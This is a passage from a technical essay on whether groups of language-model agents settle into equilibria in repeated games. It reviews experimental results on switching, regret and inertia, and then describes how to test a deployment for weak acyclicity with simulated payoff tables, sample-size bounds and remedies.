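Experiments on shared resources have not tested oblivious agents either. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), agents harvest from a resource that regrows, such as the fish in a lake, and negotiate between harvests. *Theory of Scene* (2026) removes the negotiation but still shows every agent what the others took. Its pool holds up to 100 units and doubles after each harvest, so the agents can together take half of a full pool every time. If they take too much, the pool collapses permanently. Arslan and Yüksel's convergence theorem excludes such irreversible changes, so it would not cover this game even if agents saw only their own harvests.

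In another kind of experiment, models write complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and successful strategies then spread through a simulated population. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) tested 12 combinations of model and prompt. When there was no noise and each type started in equal numbers, cooperative strategies took over more often than aggressive or neutral ones in 10 of the 12 combinations. These populations settle because selection removes strategies, so the result doesn't show that an individual agent would adjust its behaviour in the same direction.

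### Do the agents make better replies?

None of these studies reports how often a change of action was a better reply. For the two-road game, though, the published figures are enough for an estimate. Leaving the slower road is always a better reply to the previous day's traffic, and leaving the faster one never is. Ezaki and colleagues report how often agents and people switched after each kind of day in groups of 20:

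| Group | Switched after a slow day | Switched after a fast day |
|---|---|---|
| GPT agents told both roads' travel times | 77% | 46% |
| GPT agents told the emptier road and warned that others may switch to it | 3% | 100% |
| People told both roads' travel times | 45% | 39% |
| People given the same tip and warning | 47% | 43% |
| For comparison: better replies with 50% inertia | 50% | 0% |

The agents that received the warning stayed when moving would have been a better reply, and the few that reached the faster road left it the next day.

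When agents were told both travel times, about four fifths of their switches were better replies, compared with about three fifths for people. Yet the agents averaged 73 minutes per trip and the people 62. The people didn't settle either, but they didn't all move at once. Some usually took the road that had been less crowded and others usually avoided it, and these habits lasted through the session. The GPT agents had much weaker individual habits.

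In the report, an average of about 99% of the agents that saw only their own trips switched roads each day, and 96% ended up on the road that had been less crowded the day before. So about 96% of their switches were better replies to the previous day. But hardly any of these switches shortened the trip, because nearly everyone made the same better reply. An agent that left a road with 48 others on it usually arrived on a road that was just as full.

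In other games, the agents' moves could not be explained even as replies to the previous round. When one action is always better, as in Harmony or the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that alternates between two actions chooses the better one only every other time it moves.

In the other experiments, researchers could count better replies directly from the records of each agent's choices. In the minority game, for example, leaving the losing side is a better reply unless the last split was six to five. For every game, it would be useful to report the share of changes that were better replies to the last round and, as a measure of inertia, the share of agents that kept their action although they had a better reply.

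### Low regret

Another way to judge agents is by their regret, meaning how much more they would have earned by always playing the best single action. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, found that language models' average regret often fell towards zero as play continued, including in repeated games. But they concentrated on agents that learn after each round what every action would have earned, and oblivious agents don't get this information. Low regret also doesn't show that agents have settled, because they may still be cycling between actions.

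The agents in the two-road game had high regret. Those that saw only their own trips averaged 96 minutes, while an agent that always stayed on one road would have averaged about 60. One likely reason is that language models rely heavily on recent outcomes. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) had models choose repeatedly, without opponents, and learn from the results. Over 100 rounds, 78% to 91% of their choices matched a rule that follows recent outcomes, and in most tasks they improved little.

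Goodyear and colleagues define "regret" in a way that is more relevant to settling, as how much more an agent could have earned in that round by choosing differently. If every agent's regret is zero, they are at a pure equilibrium. In the two-route game, regret was four to five times lower with summaries than with full conversations. Agents also settled better in the three-route game when the prompt reported their regret instead of their payoff, but an agent that sees only its own rewards could not calculate this regret.

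### How much inertia do the agents have?

An agent that chooses between two actions at random, picking one of them with the same probability $p$ each round, changes its action with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is never more than 50%. Rates above 50% therefore show that agents are actively avoiding their previous action, as Lorè and colleagues point out. Qwen 2.5 changed its action 94% of the time without messages, and the agents in the two-road game did so even more often, so both had less inertia than agents choosing at random.

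Maini and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that this matters. Suppose three agents each name 20 and the target is 90, so the total is 30 too low. If one agent adds 30 and the others don't change their numbers, the total hits the target. If all three add 30, the total is 60 too high. On average, the language models' total changed by 139% of the error, compared with 77% for people. A group of models that was 30 too low would typically end up about 12 too high.

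In groups of 10 to 17 people, 19% of the players kept one number throughout a game, which made the task easier for the rest. No language-model agent did this. Maini and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 14B, to keep its previous number more often, and it went from almost never keeping its number to almost always keeping it. Groups often solved the most games, and in the fewest rounds, with versions from the middle of training.

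This is what the theory of inertia predicts. Suppose each of $n$ agents corrects the whole error alone, but stays put with probability $\lambda$. Exactly one of them moves with probability

$$n(1-\lambda)\lambda^{n-1},$$

which is zero if agents always move or never move. It is highest at $\lambda = 1-1/n$, where it is 44% for three agents and 38% for 17.

Agents may make little use of a source of randomness even when they are given one. In one version of the minority game, Chong and colleagues put a private random number in each agent's prompt every round. The obvious way to randomise with it was to pick side A if the number was below one half, but Gemini Pro's choices matched that rule only 58% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The number made copies of Gemini Pro act less alike in two of the three group compositions where this could be measured, but it didn't make them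 earn more than Flash-Lite.

### Stronger models and mixed groups

Stronger models are not reliably better at spreading out. A single Gemini Pro agent among ten Flash-Lite agents lost 0.13 per round, while the others lost 0.25. When six Pro agents faced five Flash-Lite agents, the Pro agents lost 0.46 and the others 0.13. A stronger model may therefore help its user only while few others use it. Chong and colleagues stress that this was a pilot with one pair of models and one to three runs for each mix of agents.

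Other comparisons are mixed. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, found that when three or four agents shared a limited resource, groups of larger models overloaded it more often. But Chong and colleagues note that the prompts varied along with model size. Sinishaw and colleagues found that the two models that coordinated best with one copy of themselves did much worse in games with four or more agents.

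Longer reasoning doesn't always help either. When Ezaki and colleagues turned on reasoning in GPT-5.4-mini, trip times after the warning fell from about 92 minutes to between 70 and 75. Reasoning had the opposite effect on the newer GPT-6 Luna. Its agents never got stuck on one road without reasoning, but they did in all ten runs at the default reasoning level. Most of their explanations mentioned that other drivers might switch.

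Mixing models has not solved the problem so far. In the number game, small mixed groups that received numerical feedback needed 13.8 rounds on average, more than small groups of any single model. Giving copies of one model different information may work better. When Ezaki and colleagues gave the warning to five of 20 agents and travel times to the rest, trips took 65 minutes, compared with 71 when no agent received the warning and 95 when all of them did.

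People can also compensate for agents that move together, but the agents' users may end up worse off. In groups of 15 agents and five people, the agents mostly crowded onto one road and the people learned to take the other. Trips averaged 44 minutes for the people and 80 for the agents. This is not an equilibrium, since one agent could have cut its trip to 44 minutes by taking the people's road.

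### Prompts, familiar games and few rounds

Small changes to a prompt can reverse these results. GPT-4 forgave a single defection once Akata and colleagues told it that the other player sometimes makes mistakes. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), models that did relatively well in the prisoner's dilemma in English often did worse in Vietnamese, and vice versa. In the two-road game, the instruction to consider other drivers' reactions may have encouraged the agents to try to outguess one another. Each result therefore applies to a particular combination of prompt and model, and an operator who edits the instructions may get a different result.

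The famous games also appear in models' training data, so models may repeat a textbook answer instead of responding to their rewards. Akata and colleagues labelled the options F and J, and Lorè and colleagues left out the games' names, but a model can still recognise a game from its reward table. The results may therefore make models look better or worse than they would be in an unfamiliar setting. Agents in a deployed system, where they aren't given a reward table, could also do better or worse than in these experiments.

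The games are short, which is a bigger problem for results that look stable than for groups that cycle. Ten stable rounds don't show that play would stay stable for a thousand, and agents that are still approaching equilibrium after 40 rounds might reach it later. In the cycling groups, even a 49:1 split between two roads is only 24 better replies from balance, so 60 rounds would be enough to settle if agents moved one at a time.

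Longer games need not require more decisions from the model. Flint and colleagues measured once how likely a model is to choose each name for a given memory, then used those probabilities to simulate large groups. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) uses the same method and allows up to 100,000 rounds per group. Researchers could also do this for the two-road game. If they sorted travel times into three bands, there would be 7,776 possible histories of five days of trips on two roads. Asking the model ten times about each history would take about 78,000 decisions, fewer than the 118,000 in the main experiment.

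## How could a deployment be tested for weak acyclicity?

A company or platform that can simulate its agents can check directly whether their game is weakly acyclic. Nobody can list everything a language model might do, so the test covers a few policies for each agent. A policy could be a model version, a set of instructions or a fixed rule for choosing servers. The test has five steps:

1. List a few policies for each agent.
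2. Simulate every combination of policies many times, with runs long enough to include delayed effects such as queues.
3. Estimate each agent's average reward in each combination.
4. Draw the better-reply graph, with an arrow wherever one agent gains by changing its policy while the others keep theirs.
5. Find the traps, which are the groups of joint behaviours that better replies never leave.

The deployment passes if every trap is a single joint behaviour, because that joint behaviour is then a pure equilibrium.

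Researchers have used the first three steps for over twenty years under the name empirical game-theoretic analysis. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) describes applications to auctions, financial markets and cybersecurity. In most of this work, researchers look for equilibria. Confirming a pure equilibrium requires simulating only that joint behaviour and the ones that differ from it in one agent's behaviour. Traps can be anywhere in the graph, so a test for them has to cover much more of it.

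In one example from Wellman and colleagues' survey, three bidders take part in three auctions in a row. Each bids 30%, 50% or 70% of what the next item would be worth to it. With payoffs averaged over 10,000 simulations of each combination of bidding strategies, the game passes the test for weak acyclicity. From every combination, a sequence of at most three better replies leads to the only pure equilibrium, where all three bid 30%.

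One arrow in this graph is doubtful. When all three bid 50%, each earns 36.8, and a bidder that switches to 30% earns 36.9. If switching actually lowered the bidder's earnings, all three bidding 50% would be a second equilibrium. The game would still be weakly acyclic, but the bidders might settle there instead.

### Drawing the graph and finding the traps

Suppose five agents have four policies each, which gives $4^5 = 1{,}024$ joint behaviours. From each one, any of the five agents can switch to any of its three other policies, so there are 15 possible changes. Each change links two joint behaviours, so the graph has 1,024 × 15 / 2 = 7,680 arrows if there are no ties.

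A program can find the traps by sorting the joint behaviours into strongly connected components. Two joint behaviours belong to the same component if better replies lead from each to the other, and a component with no arrow leading out is a trap. A standard algorithm finds the components with two searches. The first follows arrows as far as possible before backtracking, and records the order in which it finishes with each joint behaviour. The second starts from the joint behaviour that the first search finished last and follows the arrows backwards. Everything it reaches forms one component, which it removes before repeating the process from the last-finished joint behaviour that remains.

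A laptop can process a graph of this size in a fraction of a second. *Swim till You Sink* (Hakim, Milionis and colleagues, 2024) shows that the program doesn't need all the arrows. If an agent's four policies earn 1, 2, 3 and 4 while the other agents keep their policies fixed, the arrows from 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 4 are enough, because the other three arrows only skip steps along the same path. This halves the number of arrows to 3,840.

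A tester who only needs to know whether the deployment passes can mark the pure equilibria, then follow the arrows backwards from them and mark every joint behaviour reached. The deployment passes if every joint behaviour is marked.

### How many simulations are enough?

Simulation is the expensive part. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the tester wants every estimate to be within $\varepsilon$ of the true average. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of $m$ independent runs misses by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$. With $R$ rewards to estimate, the chance that any of them misses is at most $R$ times as large. Keeping this below $\delta$ requires

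$$m \ge \frac{\ln(2R/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

With five agents and 1,024 combinations, there are 5,120 average rewards to estimate. To be 95% confident that every estimate is within 0.025 of the true value, the formula requires 9,784 runs per combination, or about 10 million in all. At one cent per run, this would cost about $100,000.

*Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues, 2019) derives a condition for getting every arrow right. The condition requires the same 9,784 runs if an agent's rewards from any two of its policies always differ by at least 0.05, and 25 times as many if the smallest difference is 0.01.

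Hoeffding's inequality allows for the noisiest possible rewards. If they vary less, a bound based on Bennett's inequality requires far fewer runs. With variance $v$, Wellman and colleagues give it as

$$m \ge 2\ln\frac{2R}{\delta}\left(\frac{1}{3\varepsilon}+\frac{v}{\varepsilon^2}\right).$$

Symmetry can reduce the amount of testing even more. If the five agents are interchangeable, only the number using each policy matters, which leaves 56 combinations and 140 different rewards.

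| Situation | Runs per combination | Runs in all |
|---|---|---|
| No further information | 9,784 | 10 million |
| Standard deviation of rewards at most 0.1 | 718 | 735,000 |
| Interchangeable agents | 6,905 | 387,000 |
| Both | 507 | 28,000 |

Testers can also adjust their results for random events. In a simulated supply-chain game, customer demand varied randomly and affected everyone's profits. Each run took seven hours of computing time, and adjusting for demand reduced the number of runs needed by up to half.

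Testers can also use fewer runs if they stop sampling once an arrow's direction is clear. Rowland and colleagues tested several versions of this idea, and the ones with looser confidence bounds needed roughly a tenth as many runs. But close comparisons can use up the available runs. In a 900-arrow game between soccer-playing programs, some of the stricter versions used most of their 100,000 runs on a few combinations and got many other arrows wrong. If there is an exact tie, no such method is guaranteed to stop. *Estimating α-Rank by Maximizing Information Gain* (2021) instead proposes sampling the rewards most likely to change the final result.

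### Near-ties and changed rewards

If there is a single equilibrium, a pass depends on only 1,023 of the 7,680 arrows. Fifteen lead to the equilibrium from its neighbours, and each of the other 1,008 joint behaviours needs one arrow that takes it a step closer. If the tester is sure of these 1,023, the pass holds whichever way the other 6,657 point.

When all estimates are within 0.025 of the true values, an arrow is certain if the estimated gain exceeds 0.05. The tester can draw only the certain arrows and check whether they are enough to pass the test. A fail is certain if some group of joint behaviours contains no equilibrium and every arrow between the group and the rest certainly leads into the group. Otherwise the result is undecided, and the tester needs more runs where doubtful arrows could change it.

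The same method shows how much rewards can change before a game that passes might fail. If every arrow the pass depends on represents a gain of at least $g$, the game still passes when each reward changes by less than $g/2$. In the original server game, the smallest gain is 10 ms, so the game still passes if each delay changes by less than 5 ms. In the server example with partly opposed interests, when agent 1 loses 0.9 by sharing with agent 3, changes of 0.05 could remove the equilibrium.

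These guarantees allow for worst-case noise. A less cautious check is the bootstrap, in which the tester repeatedly resamples the recorded runs, redraws the graph and counts how often the verdict changes. Wellman and colleagues compared the two approaches on a small auction game, simulating each combination 20 times. The formal bound allowed payoff errors of about 5.6. The bootstrap suggested, with 95% confidence, that a bidder could gain at most 0.72 by leaving the estimated equilibrium. The true maximum gain was 0.01.

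The tester has to decide whether agents can move between policies that are exactly tied. Under the usual definition of a better reply, they never do. Hakim and colleagues treat such moves as possible but very slow, because learning agents may drift. They give an example in which agents can then leave a pure equilibrium and never return.

### Policies missing from the list

An incomplete list of policies can make a failing game pass. If the mismatcher in matching pennies can only show heads, the matcher shows heads too and the game passes. Adding tails makes the game fail. An incomplete list can also make a passing game fail, because the missing policy may be the only way out of a cycle. Fabrikant and colleagues give a game that passes with three policies per agent but becomes matching pennies when each agent's third policy is left out.

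Wellman and colleagues describe a way to extend the list of policies. After each analysis, an outer loop searches for a new policy that would do well against the current equilibrium, adds it and repeats the analysis. The most an agent could gain by using an unlisted policy can grow before it disappears. In one example with four policies added one at a time, it rose from 3 to 4 to 5, and fell to zero only when the list was complete. A language model can always receive new instructions, so its list is never complete and a pass applies only to the policies tested.

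### Tests on language-model agents

Researchers have built such reward tables for language models. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (2026) defines each player's action as a choice among 13 older models and estimates the payoffs from 80,100 simulated games.

*Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) includes a best-reply graph and a table for two sellers that each choose among six language-model pricing policies. On the published averages, this game is weakly acyclic, because each of the 36 joint behaviours is either a pure equilibrium or at most two better replies away from one.

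There are six pure equilibria. In two of them, the sellers use different policies and each earns 0.31. In the other four, each earns 0.23, and a seller could switch to some other policies and earn the same to two decimal places. Because each combination was run only 40 times, more precise data might show that those four are not equilibria. The game would probably still pass, because every joint behaviour that is not an equilibrium has a path to the two equilibria where each seller earns 0.31.

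Passing the test does not necessarily mean that customers benefit. In this market, each seller would earn 0.22 under competition and 0.34 under monopoly pricing, and in the more profitable equilibria, profits are three quarters of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

### When the table is too large

With ten agents and four policies each, there are about a million joint behaviours, and the first formula requires about 17 billion runs. If the agents are interchangeable, there are far fewer distinct combinations to test, only 176,851 for a hundred agents with four policies each. Wellman and colleagues also describe approximating a large symmetric game by one with a few players, each of whom treats the others as representing many agents. This approximation has worked reasonably well for finding equilibria in markets with up to 216 agents, but it can be arbitrarily bad and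 may hide or create cycles.

A compact description of a large game, such as a formula for the delay on each server, doesn't generally make the test easier. Mirrokni and Skopalik (2009) prove in *On the Complexity of Nash Dynamics and Sink Equilibria* that deciding whether a compactly described game has a trap with more than one member is PSPACE-complete for several common classes. These include congestion games in which agents can use several resources at once and differ in either the loads they place on them or the delays they experience. For most of the classes, even deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

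The proof uses games that simulate a computer. Some agents' actions represent its memory, another agent's action represents the position where it reads and writes, and further agents ensure that better replies carry out the program in the right order. Play can continue forever exactly when the program never stops. A general test for traps would therefore also have to determine whether any program with limited memory stops.

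Fabrikant and colleagues add that a weakly acyclic game may have no short proof that it is weakly acyclic. But these results concern the worst case. Some classes of games are already known to be weakly acyclic and need no test, such as congestion games in which each agent picks one resource and never gains when more agents pick the same one.

For other large games, a tester can follow random better replies from random starting points, simulating only the joint behaviours on each path and their neighbours. If 300 such paths all reach an equilibrium within a set time, the tester can be 95% confident that at least 99% of paths would, since $0.99^{300}$ is about 5%. This test can reveal slow convergence as well as traps, but it can easily miss a trap of four joint behaviours among a million.

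### What a pass and a fail mean

After a pass, agents that make random better replies with inertia are certain to settle eventually. The wait can still be very long, as in random games with twenty agents. For a small game, the tester can calculate the average wait from the finished graph. Let $p(a,b)$ be the chance that the agents move from joint behaviour $a$ to $b$ in one round, and $T(a)$ the average number of rounds until they settle. Then $T$ is zero at an equilibrium, and everywhere else

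$$T(a) = 1 + \sum_b p(a,b)\,T(b).$$

Five agents with four policies give at most 1,024 such equations, which a computer can solve in seconds. The answer is only as accurate as the assumed $p(a,b)$. Language-model agents that all switch at once, as in the two-road experiment, don't follow the better-reply process.

Failing the test means that agents could get stuck in a trap, but they may rarely enter it. Hakim and colleagues calculate the chance of ending in each trap when agents choose each better reply with probability proportional to its gain. In the 3×3 game with $t = 0$, agents that start at one of the four joint behaviours outside both the cycle and the equilibrium reach the equilibrium 75% of the time. The chance of reaching the equilibrium is 44% when averaged over all nine starting points.

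Failing the test can also matter for agents that adjust their probabilities gradually. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) proves that any trap that is a simple cycle attracts play under the replicator dynamic, a continuous-time version of exponential weights (*Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games*, 2025).

Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019) introduced a related tool, *α-Rank*, to rank game-playing programs, including versions of AlphaGo. It models a random walk on the graph. The walk follows better replies and very rarely accepts a loss, with larger losses less likely. Each joint behaviour's score is the share of time the walk spends there.

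This score can fail to reveal a cycle that traps agents. In the 3×3 game with $t = 0$, an agent loses 9 by leaving the equilibrium but only 1 by leaving the cycle. When loss-making moves are rare enough, the walk therefore spends nearly all its time at the equilibrium, although agents that never accept a loss can still get stuck in the cycle.

Agents can earn more in a trap than at an equilibrium. Michel Goemans, Vahab Mirrokni and Adrian Vetta introduced traps under the name sink equilibria in 2005, partly to measure how well a system performs if it never settles. In Jordan's game, each agent earns 2/3 on average while better replies cycle, but only 1/2 at the mixed equilibrium. Biggar and Shames cite a proof by Robert Kleinberg and colleagues that the advantage of cycling can be arbitrarily large in games of this kind. A deployer should therefore compare the rewards in the trap with those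 at the available equilibria before trying to remove the trap.

### Remedies after a fail

**Changing rewards** can let agents leave a cycle. In the 3×3 game with $t = 0$, a platform could pay the row agent 1.1 whenever it plays T and the column agent doesn't play L. T then becomes a better reply in the cycle, and the column agent's next better reply leads to the equilibrium, where the platform no longer pays anything. The server example where agent 1 loses 1.1 by sharing with agent 3 has no pure equilibrium. Paying agent 1 compensation of 0.2 for sharing would create one, but the platform would have to keep paying.

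**Restricting actions** is easy to test because the reward table already contains every smaller game. With five agents and four policies each, the tester can delete each of the 20 policies in turn and repeat the search for traps without running new simulations. The tester should check each result because a deletion can also create a trap by removing the only exit from a cycle.

A stronger test is to check Fabrikant and colleagues' condition that every subgame has exactly one pure equilibrium. A deployment that meets this condition would still be weakly acyclic if a fault made some policies unavailable. Checking it here means examining $15^5 = 759{,}375$ subgames, which is feasible once the table exists.

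**Staggering updates** prevents agents from all leaving a server together, but it can't create a way out of a trap, because the test already assumes only one agent moves at a time. It mainly helps when a deployment passes the test but its agents still oscillate. The update order should be random rather than a fixed rotation.

**Inertia** has the same benefit. Unlike strict turn-taking, it also lets several agents move at once by chance, which is the only way out of some traps. Escaping other traps requires random search.

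**Communication** lets agents agree on an equilibrium they would not reach through better replies. In the 3×3 game with $t = 0$, both would agree to play (T,L) and earn 9 each. If no pure equilibrium exists, a shared signal can still coordinate them on a correlated equilibrium. But the agents are then no longer oblivious, and sellers could use the same channel to keep prices high.

*CoopEval* (2026) compares mechanisms meant to sustain cooperation between language-model agents, and reports payoffs for pairs of models under these mechanisms. A deployer could build a similar payoff table with and without a communication channel, and check whether the channel removes the trap.
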